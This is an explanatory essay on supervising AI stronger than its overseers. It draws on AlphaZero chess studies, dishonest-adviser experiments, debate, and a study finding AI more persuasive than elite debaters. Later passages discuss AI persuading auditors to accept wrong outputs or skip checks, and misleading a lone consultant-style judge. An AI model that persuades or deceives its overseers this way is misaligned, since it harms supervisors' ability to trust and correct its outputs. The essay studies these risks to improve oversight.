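In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans, and kept the patterns that were absent from a set of human games and that another AI could learn from. They turned these into chess puzzles.

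In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four leading grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more puzzles. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set than in the first, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. People can therefore learn at least some of a superhuman machine's knowledge.

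But the researchers chose only ideas that another AI could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters were also among the people best able to learn it, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. They had good reason to trust AlphaZero, which had no incentive to mislead them. The study also counted choosing AlphaZero's moves as success, whereas a supervisor needs to know when to disagree with the AI.

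Amateurs have tried to recreate that problem by adding dishonest advisers. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a person played against the chess engine Komodo 12 with three human advisers. One was honest, and the other two tried to make the player lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers. One informal game can't show how often people recognize bad advice, but chess makes such experiments easier to run because an engine can evaluate every move afterwards.

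Chess also shows why it matters how a debate ends. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a beginner at Go can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but she can have two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end. Chess advisers don't have time to do this during a real game. Suppose one says that capturing a pawn will give the opponent a winning attack in eight moves, and another says that the attack will fail. They can show the player the moves they expect, but the player still has to evaluate the position where those moves end, which may be as difficult as the original decision.

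It would be useful to know how the problem changes as the advisers improve. A player rated 1,500 might find it easier to choose between advisers rated 1,800 and 2,100 than between advisers rated 2,700 and 3,300. The second pair differ much more in skill. By the Elo formula, the weaker adviser would score only 3% against the stronger one, compared with about 15% in the first pair. But both advisers in the second pair play so well that the player might not notice the difference.

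### When the AI is more convincing than any expert

A supervisor who can't evaluate an argument may judge it by how convincing it sounds. AI now has a large advantage over people in sounding convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with people who had strong incentives to do well, including cash prizes of up to £1,000.

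In the first of four experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted about something non-political. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

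| Human persuader | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation but weren't significantly more persuasive. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

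The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words and made it wait about as long as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The experiments don't show that AI is better at persuading people of falsehoods. Whether to support a policy has no agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't count how many people accepted a wrong one. Participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons, since the researchers instructed the AI to persuade them by providing information. But the AI's skill at persuasion would be a problem for any supervisor who accepts an output because the case for it sounds strong.

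How much she learns from being convinced depends on how often a wrong output would convince her too:

odds that it is right, once she is convinced = odds beforehand × (chance that a right output convinces her ÷ chance that a wrong one does).

Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are right, so the odds that a given output is right are 4 to 1. If the AI's arguments convince the supervisor to accept about 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, she accepts 72 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, so the odds that an accepted output is right are 12 to 1. If a more persuasive AI convinces her to accept about 98% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones, she accepts 78 right outputs and 18 wrong ones, and the odds are only about 4.4 to 1. She feels sure more often, but her certainty is now almost no evidence that an output is right. Kenton and colleagues' judges were in this position when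 a single consultant chose its own answer.

Persuasion is less dangerous when the supervisor can check something for herself, such as by redoing a multiplication or running a line of code. But the AI may be able to persuade her that she doesn't need to check. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

Debate is meant to address this by giving the AI an opponent that is just as persuasive. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using AI often decide whether to accept a model's answer after hearing only that model defend it, as in consultancy.

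A supervisor could also limit how much the AI writes and how fast. This would give her time to check each claim, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it would make the AI less persuasive. But the limited AI still changed people's views about as much as coached elite debaters did, so she would not be safe from persuasion. A strict limit could also leave too little room for the evidence she needs. For example, 51 words may be too few for an honest AI to explain step 412 of an argument, but more than enough for a dishonest one to claim that the step is standard.
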